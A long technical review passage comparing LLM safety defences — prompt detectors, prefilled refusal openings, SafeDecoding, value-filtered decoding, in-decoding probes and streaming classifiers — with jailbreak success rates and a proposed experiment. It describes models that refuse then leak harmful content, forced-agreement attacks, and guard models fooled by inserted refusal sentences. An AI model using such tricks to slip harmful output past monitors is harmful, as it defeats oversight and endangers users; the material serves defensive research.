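The ToxicChat figures for GradSafe, GCD and SafeDecoding are consistent with the full test set of 5,083 prompts, 366 of them harmful. The figures without a defence are consistent with 99 harmful prompts and a denominator of about 200. If that denominator counts only harmless prompts, the published rates are right. If it counts all the prompts, the model refused up to 30.7% of the harmless ones.

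GCD's attack success on ToxicChat is 27.3% and greedy decoding's is 32.3%, but the two rows are not directly comparable because one counts flags and the other counts refusals. The gap is also only about five of the 99 harmful prompts, so it could easily be chance.

The mismatch also inflates the undefended models' precision, which depends on how common harmful prompts are. They make up 7% of the full ToxicChat set but at least a third of the smaller sample. Greedy decoding has a precision of 68% in the table, but the same refusal rates would give about 15% to 25% on the full set.

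GCD's XSTest and AdvBench figures match those for Llama-2 alone in a second table, so the first table's results are not the averages over several models that its caption describes. The tables disagree on ToxicChat, where the second gives Llama-2 an attack success rate of 15.4%, apparently from a third sample with 182 harmful prompts. In the second table, four newer small models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families have rates between 22.0% and 31.3%. The paper also says that GCD transfers to Mixtral-8×7B and Qwen-2-7B, but it gives only timings for them separately.

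### Did the second anchor improve detection?

GCD flagged 395 ToxicChat prompts and GradSafe flagged 322, so GCD cannot have simply kept GradSafe's "Sure" test and added a "Sorry" test. Requiring prompts to meet a second condition could only have reduced the number flagged.

Chiniya and colleagues' examples raise the same problem. They show six "wins" for GCD, three from each test set, and GradSafe flagged none of them. In one XSTest pair, GradSafe flagged a harmless question about whittling a knife but missed a version that mentioned killing someone. Something in the "Sure" test itself must have changed. The larger set of harmful templates is a likely reason, since the threshold on ToxicChat was apparently still close to 0.25.

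GradSafe missed all six prompts, so the wins are examples of better detection and can't show that a prefill stops leakage after a flag. The team reports that Llama-2 already refused the three ToxicChat prompts without help. The three XSTest answers begin with "I'm sorry" instead of the stated preset, so they may well be the model's ordinary refusals too.

GradSafe can also be improved without a second anchor. *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents GradCoo, a detector that uses only "Sure". It ignores the sign of each gradient value and compares the prompt with both harmful and harmless references. On ToxicChat it beat GCD on both recall and precision, flagging 77.9% of harmful prompts with a precision of 71.4%. On XSTest its recall was slightly higher than GCD's (92.5% against 91.0%), but its precision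 was lower (88.9% against 92.4%).

### An experiment that would isolate the prefill

To find out what the prefill adds, a researcher would have to keep the detector fixed and change only what follows a flag. The detector would first select a set of harmful prompts, and the same model would then answer all of them under three arrangements:

| Arrangement | What follows a flag | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
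| Detect-only | Ordinary sampling | Leakage $L_d$ |
| Prefilled refusal | Preset tokens, then ordinary sampling | Leakage $L_p$ |
| Hard block | A fixed message | Leakage is zero by design |

The prefill reduces leakage by $L_d - L_p$. An operator could prevent the remaining leakage, $L_p$, by switching to a hard block.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a similar design for simulated household robots in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*. They kept the robot's planning model fixed, varied the safety system, and reported missed detections separately from actual harm. The two measures sometimes ranked the systems differently. With GPT-4o as the planner, RoboGuard missed 82% of harmful instructions, and the robot caused the intended harm in 24% of cases. Llama Guard 3 Vision, when it checked plans together with the camera image, missed only 66% but allowed harm in 34%.

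The prefill experiment should include jailbreaks that the detector flags but the model answers. It should also include harmless prompts that the detector flags by mistake, to test whether the model still helps after the prefilled "Sorry". AdvBench would be nearly useless here, because Llama-2 already refuses almost all of its prompts and $L_d$ would be close to zero.

Each prompt needs many sampled answers at several stated temperatures, plus one greedy answer. If Chiniya and colleagues are right, leakage should rise with temperature under detect-only and stay low with the prefill. A harmful greedy answer under detect-only would have a cause other than random sampling, and the prefill might or might not prevent it.

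Judges should read every answer to the end. They could be three models deciding by majority vote, as in Howard and colleagues' work. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), where a flag triggers a change to the model's activations, offers another option. It uses judges from different model families to label each answer safe or unsafe, and tells them to treat refusals, safe redirections and irrelevant answers as safe. An opening apology could sway a judge, so people should check a sample of the labels, and the judges could score the answers with the preset words removed.

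The number of prompts limits how small a leakage rate the experiment can detect. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, 4.0% of attacks on 300 prompts succeeded, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3% to 6.9%. Even if a model with a prefilled refusal answered 300 flagged prompts once each and gave no harmful answers, the true leakage rate could still be about 1%.

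## Does a forced refusal opening keep the rest of the answer safe?

A forced refusal opening usually keeps the rest of the answer safe. Most models finish a refusal when given its first words, and even models without safety training do so for most plainly worded harmful requests. But the effect depends on the wording of the opening and on the model's training. A model fine-tuned on harmful data can apologise and then give the full answer.

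### Refusal openings on models without safety training

Qi and colleagues tested the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which had been trained to predict text but not to refuse. They started the model's answer with the opening words of a refusal, let the model continue, and had GPT-4 judge the result. The table gives the share of their 330 harmful instructions that got a harmful answer.

| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
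|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |

Every opening prevented most of the harmful answers, and more explicit wording worked better. "I apologize, but I cannot" has few natural continuations other than a refusal, while an apology alone can lead to many things. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models learned this pattern from ordinary text, where people who say they can't do something rarely go on to do it.

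The safety-trained versions of both models gave no harmful answers with any of the openings. This is weak evidence that the openings help such models, because without an opening Llama-2 also gave no harmful answers and Gemma gave them to only 2.1% of the instructions. An operator who acts on a detector's flag needs to know whether an opening works on prompts that the model would otherwise answer, and for a safety-trained model many of those are jailbreaks. The Prefix Guidance test did use jailbreaks, but it also used a classifier and scored answers by phrase matching, so its results don't show how much the opening itself achieved.

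Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *ALIGNBEAM*, tested a longer opening on a newer base model, Llama-3.1-8B, as a baseline for their own decoding method. They started each answer with "I cannot comply with that request because" and used classifiers to judge whether the answer was harmful.

| Test set | Harmful, no opening | Harmful, forced opening |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 47.5% | 1.0% |
| HarmBench, standard | 50.9% | 8.4% |
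| HarmBench, contextual | 46.8% | 11.3% |
| Sorry-Bench | 65.1% | 25.5% |

Every prompt here is harmful and got the opening, so the two columns correspond to the leakage rates $L_d$ and $L_p$ for a detector that never misses. The opening removed nearly all the leakage on AdvBench but left more than a third of it on Sorry-Bench, which covers a wider range of requests.

Base models also produce a lot of incoherent text, which the classifiers correctly label harmless. Without the forced refusal opening, the classifiers labelled 51.7% of the answers to AdvBench and the standard HarmBench prompts harmless, but only 16.9% contained a recognised refusal phrase. So a harmless answer from a base model isn't necessarily a refusal, and the results may not carry over to a model that writes fluently.

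### Why do the first words have so much influence?

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied the reverse case, in which an attacker forces the answer to open with agreement. On 100 harmful prompts, this cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusals from 100 to 3. Kwon then looked for the part of the response where changing the model's activations could restore the refusals.

In one experiment, Kwon recorded the model's average activations early in the response, both when it refused normally and when it complied after the forced agreement. Adding the difference to the early part of the response restored the refusal rate to 74% on 100 new prompts. Adding it to the whole response raised the rate only slightly more, to 78%, while adding it only at the first token brought the rate to just 13%. A random change of the same size had no effect. The same procedure restored the refusal rate to 69%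 on Phi-3-mini, a model from another family.

A simpler change, adding only the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, showed the same pattern. It restored 42% of refusals when Kwon applied it to the first half of a short response, but only 6% when he applied it to the second half, even at double strength. Whether the model refuses therefore depends mostly on the early part of the response, which extends well beyond the first token.

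Kwon also tested how the forced opening affects what follows by blocking early generated tokens' attention to it. Attention is how a language model draws information from earlier tokens. The block raised refusals from 3% to 24%, while a control that removed an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt gave 1%. In the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same block cut harmful content from 64% of answers to 25%, while the control left it at 64%.

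The base model was never trained to refuse, so an agreeing opening has no such training to suppress. Kwon concludes that the opening works mainly through ordinary conditioning, in which the model continues whatever text it already has. Safety training adds a smaller effect. When the block made a compliant continuation less likely, the safety-trained model moved about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did.

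Ordinary conditioning would also explain why refusal openings work on Qi and colleagues' base models. But a refusal opening makes further refusal likely only if the model has learned that text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one, and further training can change that.

Kwon changed activations and wrote no refusal words, so the 74% does not measure how well a prefilled refusal works. Most of the models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Kwon also identified refusals by matching phrases, although a separate check for harmful content gave consistent results. Random sampling may also make changing activations less effective. In one check, the harmfulness direction restored 50% of refusals under greedy decoding but only 21% when sampling at $T = 0.7$.

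### What can be proved about a forced refusal?

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, offer a formal argument that forcing a refusal can be as safe as a hard block. It appears in an appendix to a paper about passing a detector's warning to the model as advice. They define refusal-constrained decoding as a rule that makes the answer to every flagged prompt equal a fixed refusal $\rho$:

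$$\Pr(Y = \rho \mid x) = 1 \quad \text{whenever } f(x) = 1$$

The proof has two cases. If the detector doesn't flag the prompt, this rule and a hard block both sample from the same model. If it does, both return $\rho$. Their answers therefore have the same distribution and the same risk.

The proof is correct, but it covers only a decoder that forces the entire refusal and adds nothing after it. This is a hard block, except that the refusal text passes through the decoder.

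Huang and colleagues then drop the constraint. They write $\beta$ for the largest chance that a flagged prompt gets an unsafe answer, so the risk is at most $\beta$ higher than with a hard block. To estimate $\beta$, they use the margin $\kappa_t$, which is how far the logit of the $t$-th refusal token exceeds that of its closest competitor. For a refusal of $K$ tokens, with $m$ other tokens in the vocabulary competing at each step, their bound at $T = 1$ simplifies to:

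$$\beta \leq \sum_{t=1}^{K} \frac{m}{m + e^{\kappa_t}}$$

Each term is the chance of failing to sample one refusal token in the worst case, where every other token in the vocabulary has a logit exactly $\kappa_t$ lower. At temperature $T$, $\kappa_t/T$ replaces $\kappa_t$.

Suppose the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens and the margin is 15. At $T = 1$, the refusal token is over three million times as likely as any other single token, but there are so many others that the bound on the chance of sampling one of them is still about 4%. At $T = 2$, the bound is about 99%. Lowering it to 1% would take a margin of 16.4 at $T = 1$ and 32.7 at $T = 2$. The bounds for each token add up, so a five-token refusal with a margin of 15 at each step has a bound of 19% at $T = 1$ and no useful bound at $T = 2$.

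Real models do much better than this worst case. The models that Howard and colleagues tested kept most of their greedy refusals even at $T = 2$. Few competing tokens are nearly as likely as the top one, and truncation removes most of the others. The formula also counts any departure from the template as a failure, even if the model refuses in other words.

The bound is too optimistic because it treats an answer as safe once the model has produced the $K$ refusal tokens, whatever comes next. It limits the chance that the model fails to produce those tokens, but the model could still produce them and then give a harmful answer.

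Huang and colleagues also recommend forcing just one key token, which they say is enough to make $\beta$ zero, and then letting the model generate freely. Their proof assumes that the rest of the template follows "by determinism of the grammar", but a language model that samples its words has no such grammar. In the five-token example, forcing the first token removes one of the five terms, which lowers the bound from 19% to 15%. The base version of Llama-2 is a counterexample, since 16.4% of its answers were harmful after a forced "I cannot". The "first-token safety" that Gradient-Controlled Decoding offers likewise does not guarantee that the rest of the answer is safe.

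The appendix also describes how to measure $\beta$. An evaluator counts the unsafe answers to $N$ flagged prompts, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true rate is no more than $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2N)}$ above the observed one. With 300 prompts and no unsafe answers, this formula gives an upper limit of 7.8% at 95% confidence, while an exact calculation gives about 1%, so the formula is needlessly cautious when failures are rare. But measuring $\beta$ requires no assumption about what follows the first token, as long as the evaluator can recognise an unsafe answer that starts with a refusal.

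### Models that refuse and then answer

A fine-tuned model can begin with a refusal and still go on to produce harmful content. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a coding model, on 300 harmful examples. They grouped 110 harmful requests by the probability that the model would begin with a refusal. Harmful content followed in 9 of the 10 cases where this probability was between 0.3 and 0.6, in 52 of the 68 where it was between 0.6 and 0.9, and in 22 of the 32 where it was above 0.9.

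Even when the model was almost certain to start by refusing, more than two-thirds of the requests still led to harmful text. The rate is slightly lower in the top group, but with 32 requests that could be chance. The model wrote its own openings, so the experiment doesn't directly measure a prefilled refusal. A prefill would have guaranteed the refusal words, though, and most of these failures happened when such words were already likely.

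Tian and colleagues responded with a training method called SafeHold. It keeps the model's first-token probabilities close to those of the original safety-trained model and also trains the model on complete refusals. The two parts together worked better than either alone in all 15 combinations of model and test set.

In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026), researchers deliberately mixed harmful examples into news-classification data and fine-tuned a model on it. In a second run, they placed "I'm sorry, I can't help you." before the harmful material. The refusal made almost no difference to the harm scores on three safety tests, which were 96.8, 54.5 and 95.5 without it and 96.5, 57.5 and 95.0 with it. These results are hard to reconcile with Chiniya and colleagues' claim that a forced opening would ensure refusal even after fine-tuning.

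This behaviour can also occur in models trained on harmless data. Chawla and colleagues saw it in DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, which was trained to solve maths problems. Their method blends in the token probabilities of a small safety-trained model at the start of the answer. When they blended the first six tokens, DeepSeek-Math would refuse and then carry on with the harmful answer. They suggest this happened because its training included no examples of what should follow a refusal. Blending the first 20 tokens made the behaviour much less common but did not eliminate it.

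An answer can also refuse part of a request and disclose the rest. Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026), in *BioDisclose*, call this "refuse-then-leak" and designed their scoring to catch it. They sent 480 requests for sensitive biomedical knowledge to five current systems, framing each request as, for example, academic work or role-play. A program graded every answer on four levels: refusal, general concepts, technical details and a complete procedure. If an answer opened with a refusal but then gave technical details, its grade depended on the details.

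Depending on the model, between 9.2% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 64.0% (Qwen 3.7 Max) of answers contained technical details or more, but at most 5.8% contained a complete procedure. These rates include answers that never refused, so they don't measure how often a model refused and then gave technical details anyway. A test that checks only whether the model refused could miss many of these partial disclosures when an answer opens with an apology.

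### How should an evaluator score an answer that starts with an apology?

Phrase matching counts every prefilled refusal as a success, even if harmful instructions follow, because the prefilled words match a listed refusal phrase. Chawla and colleagues, for example, use 22 phrases, including "sorry" and "I cannot", and accept a match anywhere in the answer.

Chawla and colleagues seem to have avoided this error in their test of a forced opening. The opening contained "I cannot", yet they report refusal rates of 82.0% on the standard HarmBench prompts and 63.0% on Sorry-Bench, so they must have searched only the text the model added. Even with the opening left out, the search can count a harmful answer as a refusal, because their list also includes "illegal" and "harmful", which can easily appear in a warning that precedes harmful instructions.

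Phrase matching can also fail badly in the other direction, by missing safe answers. When the team used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the safety-trained model in their method, a classifier judged 99.6% of the AdvBench answers harmless, but only 7.1% contained a listed phrase. A low refusal rate under phrase matching may therefore mean only that safe answers used wording not on the list.

Refusal phrases can mislead even a classifier that reads the whole answer. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested nine guard models, which are classifiers trained to recognise harmful prompts and answers. They added a refusal sentence to answers known to be harmful, left everything else unchanged, and counted how often the verdict changed from harmful to harmless.

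WildGuard was the most vulnerable when a complete sentence of apology and refusal came first. It originally caught 67.4% of the harmful answers in its own test set. Adding the sentence made it miss a further 37.7% of the set, leaving about 30% caught. Neutral sentences in the same position, such as a fact about Paris, changed less than 1% of verdicts.

The likely cause is the guard's training data. WildGuard was trained on 21,286 answers to harmful prompts, about half of them refusals. All of those refusals were labelled "harmless", so nothing in training taught the model that a refusal can come before harmful text. Two guards trained on a more varied set of safe answers were much less affected. Refusal sentences changed their verdicts about 5% of the time, not much more than the neutral sentences did.

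The opening "I apologize" changed 7.1% of WildGuard's verdicts, and the longer "I apologize, but I cannot" changed 16.0%. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, switching from the shorter opening to the longer one reduced harmful answers from 14.4% to 2.1% on Llama-2 and from 14.1% to 1.0% on Gemma. A longer opening therefore makes harmful answers less likely, but also makes a guard more likely to miss those that remain.

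Prefilling a refusal can weaken a guard that screens the finished answer. The operator could remove the preset words before screening, but if they were only "Sorry" and the model added "I can't help with that" itself, part of the refusal would remain. Refusal sentences in the middle or at the end of an answer also caused the guards to misjudge answers, and in the worst case they changed WildGuard's verdict on 59.4% of harmful answers.

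Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by suppressing a small set of components inside each guard. Across seven guards, the average share of verdicts that changed after an opening refusal fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while accuracy on ordinary answers stayed about the same. Researchers who measure leakage after a prefilled refusal should first run the same kind of test on their judge, by adding refusals to answers known to be harmful.

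### What does an opening do in a model that reasons first?

An operator can force a reasoning model to begin either its reasoning or its final answer with a refusal. The choice matters because the answer depends on both the prompt and the reasoning. If the refusal comes at the start of the reasoning, later reasoning can reverse it before the answer begins, whereas a refusal at the start of the answer may follow reasoning that already includes a decision to comply and a plan for doing so.

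In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested openings at the start of the reasoning in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, called R1-7B and R1-8B here. Most responses to harmful prompts began with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model eventually refused. An agreeable first word from a reasoning model is therefore a poor sign of what its answer will be.

The team forced the reasoning to start with one to eight tokens about safety, ranging from a single word such as "Safety" to "Let's think about safety first." On StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, openings of every length greatly reduced attack success.

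| Length of opening | R1-7B | R1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 37.4% |
| 1 token | 20.1% | 4.5% |
| 3 tokens | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 5 tokens | 15.7% | 7.4% |
| 8 tokens | 24.6% | 10.5% |

Longer openings were not consistently better, unlike longer refusal openings on base models. But the wording changed along with the length, so the experiment can't separate their effects. These openings also prompt the model to consider safety without committing it to a refusal, so extra words may add little.

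The eight-token opening also helped against jailbreaks, though many still succeeded. Attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 50.8% to 29.8% on R1-8B and from 39.8% to 18.4% on Qwen3-8B. The opening also had drawbacks, because the team applied it to every prompt. On R1-8B, over-refusal on XSTest rose from 5.2% to 22.4%, and accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell from 46.0% to 41.4%. On Qwen3-8B, over-refusal rose only from 1.6% to 6.0%, and the GPQA score went up.

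Yang and colleagues also trained an artificial token to make the model safer without changing the model. The token reduced attack success on StrongReject to 2.2% when placed where R1-8B begins its reasoning. A token trained in the same way but placed at the beginning of the prompt gave 41.9%, a higher rate than with no token. Position matters in these models, but the result doesn't show that refusal words would work as well in the same place.

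Llama Guard 3, one of the guards that refusal sentences can mislead, classified the StrongReject answers. The forced openings contained no refusal, but a model might write one itself and then comply, so the true attack success rates could be somewhat higher.

### Longer openings, and ending the answer after the refusal

For a model that answers directly, a longer and more explicit refusal is generally safer. In Kwon's results for agreeing openings, adding the harmfulness direction restored 86% of refusals when the forced agreement was very short, but only 6% to 12% after a long, detailed commitment. If refusals behave the same way, a model should be less likely to abandon a full sentence of refusal than a single "Sorry".

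On some prompts, most of the increase in refusals comes from steering the first few tokens of the answer. Chawla and colleagues varied how many tokens at the start of Llama-3.1-8B's answers they blended with the safety-trained model's choices. Three tokens raised the refusal rate on AdvBench from 17.5% to 92.7%, and 20 tokens raised it to 97.3%. On Sorry-Bench, the rate was 60.0% with three tokens and 68.2% with 20. These rates come from phrase matching, so they could include some answers that refused and then complied.

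A forced refusal opening, however long, doesn't control what comes after it, but an operator can cap the length of that text. When an answer in Chawla and colleagues' system opens with a standard refusal, the model may add at most 20 tokens plus the number blended, for a total of 26 in the usual setup. They introduced the cap because base models tend to ramble after a refusal. That limit leaves no room for a long procedure, but a quantity or the name of a material could still fit.

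The operator can also force the end-of-sequence token right after a complete refusal. The model then adds nothing, so leakage on flagged prompts is zero at any temperature, as Huang and colleagues' proof requires. This is effectively a hard block, and it doesn't need the language model. Letting the model continue is worthwhile only if the extra text is useful, for example to explain the refusal or to help a user whose harmless prompt the detector flagged by mistake.

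## What can be done while the answer is being written?

A hard block or a forced refusal is triggered only when a detector flags the prompt, so neither helps when the detector misses a harmful one. A method that works during generation can also use the partial answer as evidence, because it shows how the model is responding to the request. Some of these methods change the probabilities from which the decoder draws each token. Others leave the probabilities alone, check the text as it is generated, and stop the model if the text becomes harmful.

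### SafeDecoding: blending in a more cautious model

SafeDecoding (2024) builds on the observation that refusal words such as "Sorry" usually remain among the top candidates for the first token, even when a jailbreak makes "Sure" by far the most probable. The method raises the probability of these refusal words using an "expert", a copy of the model with extra safety training.

The expert takes little data and time to train. Xu and colleagues had the model answer 36 harmful requests twice each and kept the answers that GPT-4 classed as explicit refusals. Fine-tuning on these answers, at most 72 in total, takes less than a minute.

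For each of the first $m$ tokens, the decoder then follows three steps:

1. Take the $k$ most probable tokens from each model, with $k$ just large enough for the two lists to share at least $c$ tokens. Only the shared tokens remain candidates.
2. Score each candidate $x$ from its probability under the original model, $p(x)$, and under the expert, $p'(x)$:

$$P(x) = p(x) + \alpha\,\big(p'(x) - p(x)\big)$$

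3. Rescale the scores to add up to one, and choose a token by the usual rule.

The standard settings are $m = 2$, $c = 5$ and $\alpha = 3$. From the third token on, the original model writes alone.

With $\alpha = 3$, the score is three times the expert's probability minus twice the original's. The table shows an invented example in which a jailbreak also partly works on the expert. For simplicity, the five shared tokens account for all the probability.

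| First token | Original model | Expert | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 70% | 50% | 10% |
| I | 15% | 27% | 51% |
| Here | 6% | 5% | 3% |
| Sorry | 5% | 15% | 35% |
| As | 4% | 3% | 1% |

The combined probability of "Sure" and "Here", the two words that begin to comply, falls from 76% to 13%. Greedy decoding would now choose "I", which could lead to "I cannot". Random sampling would still start 13% of answers with a complying word, and applying a temperature of 2 to the new probabilities would double that to 26%. Top-p sampling at 0.8 would remove both words, but at 0.9 it would keep "Sure". In Xu and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, attack success also rose slightly as $p$ increased.

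The formula can also rule a token out. The score is negative whenever the expert's probability is less than two-thirds of the original model's, and a decoder presumably treats a negative score as zero. If the expert in the example had given "Sure" a probability of 40% instead of 50%, that word would have been ruled out. SafeDecoding is therefore most effective when the jailbreak works only on the original model.

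In the original tests, SafeDecoding cut average attack success across six jailbreak methods from 83% to 4% on Vicuna, and from 10% to under 1% on Llama-2. Each token took 7% longer on Vicuna and 3% longer on Llama-2. Scores on MT-Bench, which rates helpfulness out of 10, fell from 6.70 to 6.63 on Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 on Llama-2. The expert model on its own scored only 3.46 on Vicuna, because it refused many harmless requests.

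Xu and colleagues also tried using the expert as a detector, with much the same safety training. Against one jailbreak method on Vicuna, 70% of attacks succeeded when the expert only classified them, but none succeeded when it helped choose the first two tokens.

These tests used greedy decoding after the second token, so the results provide little evidence about random sampling. Xu and colleagues also measured success by phrase matching, which misses answers in which the model refuses and then complies. They call such answers rare but report 31 among 250 responses (12%).

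SafeDecoding did much less well in a later test by a rival team. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, used Llama Guard 3 to judge answers under seven jailbreak methods. SafeDecoding raised the share of safe answers only from 31.0% to 32.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 12.3% to 19.3% on Mistral 7B. Under one method, it lowered Qwen's share from 93.8% to 67.5%.

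The team had to train its own experts for these models, so weak experts may explain part of the result. Several of the attacks were also newer than SafeDecoding. In Chiniya and colleagues' tests, which mostly used plainer prompts, SafeDecoding stopped nearly all attacks but refused a large share of harmless requests.

### Value-filtered decoding: removing tokens that lead to harm

SafeDecoding alters the opening of every answer, including answers that would have been safe anyway. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, try to avoid such unnecessary changes. Their method depends on the "value" of a partial answer, which is the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the model continues in its usual way:

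$$V(x, y_{1:t}) = \Pr(\text{the finished answer is safe} \mid x, y_{1:t})$$

The decoder may choose a token only if the value after adding it is at least a threshold $c$. It rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens, keeping their ratios the same. In the example above, suppose "Sure" has a value of 0.10, "Here" 0.15 and the other three tokens more than 0.8. With $c = 0.5$, the filter removes "Sure" and "Here", and the probabilities of "I", "Sorry" and "As" rise to 62.5%, 20.8% and 16.7%. An older method, controlled decoding, multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\lambda V}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength, so unsafe tokens become less likely but can still be chosen.

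Calculating a value for every token in the vocabulary would be slow, so the practical algorithm works on a few candidates at each step:

1. Draw $K$ candidate tokens from the model's ordinary probabilities.
2. Estimate the value after each candidate in turn, and accept the first one that reaches $c$.
3. If every candidate fails, use the one with the highest estimated value.

The last step is a weakness, because it lets through a token that the filter has rejected. In the example, each candidate has a 24% chance of passing. Ten candidates would all fail 6% of the time, and the answer would then start with "Sure" or "Here".

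Einbinder and colleagues prove two main guarantees for a decoder that knows the exact values and always has at least one token that passes. One is that the chance of a safe ending never falls below $c$ and is never lower than under ordinary decoding. This guarantee is weak on its own, since $c = 0.5$ ensures only a 50% chance of a safe ending.

The other guarantee limits unnecessary interventions. Among the answers that would have been safe without the filter, the share in which the value ever drops below $c$ is at most

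$$\alpha(c) = \frac{c}{1-c}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1-p(x)}{p(x)}\right]$$

where $p(x)$ is the chance that the model's ordinary answer to prompt $x$ is safe, and the average covers prompts that received safe answers. If the model is safe 90% of the time on every prompt, the limit is 2.8% at $c = 0.2$, 11% at $c = 0.5$ and 44% at $c = 0.8$.

The proof tracks the odds of harm as the answer grows. With a 90% safe model, those odds start at one to nine. Among answers that end safely, the odds do not rise on average, so by Ville's inequality they have at most a one-in-nine chance of ever reaching nine times their starting level, the point at which the value falls to 0.5.

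This guarantee covers only needless changes to safe answers, so harmful answers can still get through. It also requires exact values, but a real system can only estimate them, using a small neural network that takes the model's activations as input. Einbinder and colleagues therefore set $c$ using a separate collection of safe answers, so that the filter interferes with no more than a chosen share of them. The calibrated limit applies to new prompts only if they resemble the prompts that produced those answers.

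The next table shows the share of answers that a judge model marked harmless. The last column gives the chosen limit on unnecessary interventions.

| Test set | Ordinary decoding | Controlled decoding | Value-filtered decoding | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 65% |

These safety gains came with limits that let the filter interfere with 45% to 85% of the answers that were already safe, which is surprisingly high for a method that aims to be selective. The team reports that the actual rate closely follows the limit. However, an intervention can be as small as one rejected token, and the answers stayed closer to the ordinary ones than they did under the competing methods.

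The value estimator was trained on labels from Llama-3.1-8B, which also judged the final answers. Any harm that the model fails to label as harmful could therefore be missing from both the training and the score. The main experiments also used general safety datasets instead of the jailbreak methods that defeat other defences.

### Reading the model's own judgement of a partial answer

Zhao and colleagues noticed that jailbroken models sometimes finish a harmful answer with a warning. They took this as a sign that a model can detect harm in its own text even while it continues to write. Their defence, SafeProbing, tests partway through the answer whether the model has detected harm.

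At a checkpoint, the program copies the answer so far and adds the words "Note that this is". It then measures how readily the model would continue with "illegal and unethical". The test words never become part of the real answer. If $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are the tokens of the final phrase and $s$ is the lead-in, the score is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p\big(d_i \mid x,\, y_{1:t},\, s,\, d_1, \dots, d_{i-1}\big)$$

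A low score means the warning fits the text. The program stops generation when the score falls below 2.0, which corresponds to an average probability (a geometric mean) of more than 13.5% per token. It then returns a fixed refusal instead of the answer.

Each generation step has a 20% chance of being selected as a checkpoint, so a harmful passage of ten tokens has an 89% chance of containing at least one. A checkpoint can stop a harmful answer even when greedy decoding would also have produced it, which refusal-gated decoding cannot do.

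Checking throughout the answer matters because the signal of harm can fade before the answer ends. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the score fell from 4.37 after a bland introduction to between 0.07 and 0.23 during the harmful instructions, then rose to 5.29 after a closing paragraph about protecting people from the crime, so a check only at the end would have passed the whole answer. Against one automated jailbreak method on Qwen2.5-7B, a single check at the end raised the share of safe answers only from 26.7% to 28.8%. Checking at 5% of steps raised the share to 93.1%, and checking at 20% raised it to 96.0%.

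The original model writes the answer, while a copy fine-tuned on only about 1,000 examples performs the test. Much of the signal is present even without fine-tuning. Across three jailbreak methods, the defence kept 90.3% of Qwen's answers safe without fine-tuning and 93.1% with it. The gap was wider on Mistral, at 87.4% without fine-tuning and 97.8% with it.

Across all seven jailbreak methods, SafeProbing raised the share of safe answers from 31.0% to 95.1% on Qwen and from 12.3% to 98.2% on Mistral. It wrongly stopped 18 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts on Qwen and 11 on Mistral. Scores on maths problems and general helpfulness hardly changed.

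The added time depends on the number of checkpoints. Answers took 1.12 times as long with checkpoints at 5% of steps, and 1.48 times as long at the 20% used in the main tests. Asking the model to review its finished answer took 1.30 times as long, less than the 20% setting, although Zhao and colleagues describe their overhead as lower than that of existing detection methods. The 5% setting seems the better choice, since it gives only a few points less protection.

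The defence still struggles with some attacks. One method that disguises the request still got harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B 25% of the time, Qwen3-8B 31% and GLM-4-9B 39%. The jailbreaks in these tests also targeted the models, not the defence. An attacker who knew the test phrase could look for ways to make it seem out of place.

### Streaming classifiers

A company can also train a separate model to monitor the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A "constitution" lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content in plain language. Other language models use it to write many example conversations. The team then uses these conversations to train one classifier for prompts and another for answers.

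The answer classifier gives a new score after every token. Each score predicts whether the full answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as one score exceeds a threshold. Because one high score is enough to stop the answer, the later stages of training evaluate the classifier at each position on its highest score so far.

The first prototype was far too strict for public use, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. But it held up when outside testers spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that works on most forbidden questions. No tester reported a strategy that got answers to all ten target questions in even half the detail an unprotected model gives.

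An improved version, aimed at chemical weapons, reduced attack success on an automated test from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and used 23.7% more computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty programme still turned up one universal jailbreak.

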